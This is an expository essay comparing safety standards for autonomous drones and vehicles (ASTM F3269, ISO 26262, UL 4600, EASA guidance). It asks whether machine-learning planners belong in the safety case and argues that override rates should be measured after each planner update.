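ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines a *predefined bound* that the aircraft must not cross and a *trigger threshold* at which the monitor acts. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows at 3 metres per second squared needs 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 metres to stop, so the threshold must lie at least 45 metres inside the edge of the permitted area. The run-time assurance system has failed if the drone crosses the bound, but not if it reaches the threshold, so a drone that needs fifty overrides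 a day is working correctly by this definition.

The input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, the working group applied this rule in the draft of the 2021 edition by requiring the same level for all four components as for the job the complex function does. If a planning error could destroy an aircraft, that job is at level A, the highest in aviation, and all four components must meet it. Run-time assurance therefore moves the most expensive work to simpler software rather than removing it.

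The planner does not have to meet its own assurance level. Nagarajan and colleagues do not think developers need to treat it entirely as a black box, so developers can still claim partial credit for their work on it.

The standard restricts where the planner may operate. At every point in its intended range, the aircraft must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Developers must fill any gap in this coverage or prohibit flight there. For example, a drone that can recover only by landing straight down may not cross a motorway. The 2021 edition, drawing partly on NASA's EVAA, also allows several monitors if the designer sets clear priorities between them.

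One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second recovery function behind the automatic one. A software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed this example, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the agency's first approvals will focus on models that stop learning before they enter service.

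### Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, places a safety requirement on the planner. Developers identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause and give each safety goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Parts that need no ASIL are labeled QM, for ordinary quality management.

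*ASIL decomposition* lets developers divide one safety requirement between two elements, each of which must be able to fulfil it alone. They can divide an ASIL D requirement in three ways:

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL D(D) | QM(D) |
| ASIL C(D) | ASIL A(D) |
| ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) |

The letter in brackets records the original level. Suppose the delivery vehicle has an ASIL D requirement not to drive into obstacles. With the first option, developers build the checker to ASIL D and the planner under ordinary quality management, though the planner still has a written requirement to avoid obstacles. When one element is a safety mechanism for the other, the standard recommends giving the mechanism the higher level, since it is usually smaller and simpler.

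Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Developers have to look for failures with a common cause and for *cascading failures*, in which a fault in one element spreads to the other. If they cannot show independence, the elements keep the original level. A perception program that serves both the planner and the checker would therefore have to meet ASIL D, which is very hard for a neural network. Decomposition also does not relax the targets for random hardware faults. The usual target at ASIL D is fewer than one violation of the safety goal per 100 million hours.

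A planner can also misjudge a strange scene without malfunctioning. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, does. The label QM(D) therefore shows how developers managed their work on the planner, but not whether the planner drives well.

#### Who may review the work

ISO 26262 grades the independence of reviewers from I0 to I3. At I0, the standard recommends a review, and any reviewer must be someone other than the author. I1 requires the review. At I2, the reviewer must also come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior. At I3, the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

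These grades apply to the functional safety assessment, which judges whether the vehicle as a whole has achieved functional safety. The standard recommends the assessment at ASIL B and requires it at grade I2 for ASIL C and grade I3 for ASIL D. The ASIL of the original safety goal determines the grade, so decomposition does not lower it. Even I3 allows a reviewer from another department of the same company. The reviewer examines the safety argument, so a planner that often stops the vehicle without causing danger could pass.

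### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products that operate without a human driver. Philip Koopman led the writing of its first edition, published in 2020. The standard requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. It gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address unless the developer can justify leaving them out. It does not prescribe an architecture or a number of test miles.

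ISO 26262 gives developers a fixed set of ways to divide a requirement, whereas UL 4600 lets them propose and defend their own. A developer may therefore claim that the checker makes the delivery vehicle safe whatever the planner does. The safety case then has to support everything that claim relies on, including that the checker can detect a child and that the places where the vehicle stops are safe.

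UL 4600 also requires an independent assessor, who checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The assessor can work for the developer's company if the arrangement gives enough independence. Independent assessment helps guard against assumptions the development team shares. But the assessor doesn't have to run separate tests, so someone who wants to know how many parcels the planner delivers would still have to commission them.

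The standard requires developers to track *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true in service. If a safety case includes the claim that hard stops happen less than once per 1,000 hours, the developer has to measure how often they happen, and a higher rate would show that the argument needs revision.

### Machine learning in aviation

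Aviation still has no published standard for developing machine-learning components. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Many of the planners in earlier experiments used reinforcement learning, and a supporting report on that method is due in mid-2027.

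The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works alongside them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation.

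EASA classes a planner that flies without human supervision as Level 3, or advanced automation. Earlier guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning and was open for comment until 12 August. The concept papers are guidance and are not yet binding.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, describe EASA's starting position as conservative. At first, the agency will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none that contain items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B. It also does not lower a learned component's assurance level just because the component is part of a larger system. Developers must measure the model's performance on independent data and show how well it will handle new inputs.

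EASA does not let developers lower a component's assigned level merely because the component is small. This is hard to reconcile with F3269, under which a planner can do a level A job without meeting any assurance level, as long as the four components around it meet level A. The two positions may be closer than they look, however, because EASA's rule, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, does not settle what level EASA would assign to a planner under a fully assured monitor.

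The proposed third issue may give such monitors a formal role. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposal's opening chapters, it introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system takes over a human's monitoring role. It would also allow a reduction of one assurance level for an AI system that makes operations safer overall, unless a failure would be catastrophic.

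The FAA works case by case. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who makes the decision. The function is at level D, the lowest level that still requires assurance work. This example gave Collins and the FAA a way to agree on what evidence a neural network needs, but the network does much less than a planner that flies the mission itself.

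### Missions, overrides and updates

None of these documents sets a target for how many missions a vehicle must complete. They differ more in how they treat overrides and new versions of the planner. The table leaves out ED-324 because its text is not final.

| Document | Mission success | Override rate | After a planner update |
|---|---|---|---|
| F3269-21 | Left to the customer | Scope and definitions set no limit | Aims to keep recertification small |
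| ISO 26262 | Covered only if losing the function is hazardous | No general duty to measure it | Impact analysis decides what to repeat |
| UL 4600 | Covered only if it affects safety | Measured if the safety case relies on it | Developer revises the affected argument and evidence |
| EASA guidance | Covers performance of the declared function | Requires monitoring in service, without a set rate | Change management; old approval may not carry over |

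ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of automated air freight and one of F3269's examples, shows that a mission left to the customer can fail even when the safety layer works. The study uses the architecture to keep a cargo aircraft away from populated areas. If the aircraft leaves its permitted zone, the safety layer ends the flight, which protects people on the ground but leaves the cargo undelivered.

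EASA's guidance comes closest to covering the mission. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably" within its declared operating conditions. If a developer declares that a planner's function is to find a route to the customer, the evidence for approval has to cover arrivals. But if the declared function is only to propose a flyable path, a planner whose routes never reach the customer might still qualify.

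The 2017 edition of F3269 included recommendations about the complex function that are no longer in the scope section of the 2021 edition. It recommended that manufacturers design, test and validate the function so that it performs as intended. It also described repeated overrides in one mission as a possible sign that the function was not working properly, and advised manufacturers to minimise false alarms because they reduce users' confidence and efficiency. Because these were recommendations, a manufacturer could comply without counting overrides.

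The new edition presents easy updates as a benefit, since developers can upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal further changes to the approval. This is possible because the safety proof holds for any planner. EASA assumes the opposite. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even moving an unchanged model to a different computer requires an impact analysis, and earlier certification does not carry over automatically. Retraining changes the model itself, so it would be odd to require less for it.

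### Whether the planner belongs in the safety case

The main argument for leaving the planner out is cost. Engineers cannot produce the usual certification evidence for many learned planners, and where they can, they would have to repeat much of the work after every update. If four simple components keep the aircraft safe whatever the planner commands, it makes sense to spend the verification budget on them. Koopman and Wagner's monitor/actuator pair rests on the same reasoning.

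Critics of this position can point out that overrides may cause harm even when they work as designed. Suppose the drone's recovery function is an emergency landing, and one landing in 10,000 injures someone on the ground. If the planner triggers one landing per 100 hours, the injury rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If an updated planner triggers one every 10 hours, the rate rises tenfold to 10⁻⁵, even though the monitor has missed nothing, its code is unchanged, and the proof that the drone stays inside its permitted area still holds. A developer who relied on F3269 to make updates easy might not have measured the increase.

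Shared sensors are a problem for both approaches. F3269 lets the safety layer use data from unassured sources after the input manager has checked them. Comparing two sensors can expose an error in one of them, but not fog that misleads both in the same way. ISO 26262 addresses this more directly by requiring an analysis of common causes of failure and disallowing the lower integrity level if independence fails. Both remedies require strong evidence about any perception software that the planner and the checker share, though neither requires anyone to verify the planner's choice of route. In a self-driving car, that shared software is often the part that engineers find hardest to verify.

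The planner affects whether a stop is harmful because it chooses where the vehicle is when the fallback begins, such as on one of Wuhan's elevated ring roads. A developer who applied F3269's coverage rule honestly would have to give up such roads or build a safer fallback than stopping in the lane. The standard covers a single run-time assurance system, however, so the developer would have to add the case of a hundred cars stopping at once.

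The evidence supports a position between the two sides. With a good safety layer, developers may not have to prove that the planner makes fewer than one dangerous error in a billion hours, which testing could not show anyway. They still have to show that overrides are as rare as the safety case assumes, but that is a much smaller task. About 300 flight hours without an emergency landing would support the drone example's limit of one per 100 hours, if the flights were representative. The developer could repeat such a test for each new planner, at first in simulation with a monitor that only logs.

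The more harm the fallback can do, the more evidence the planner needs. If the fallback is for a robotaxi to stop in traffic or a drone to land wherever it is, the safety case should include the override rate, and a new version of the planner should not enter service until someone has measured its override rate.
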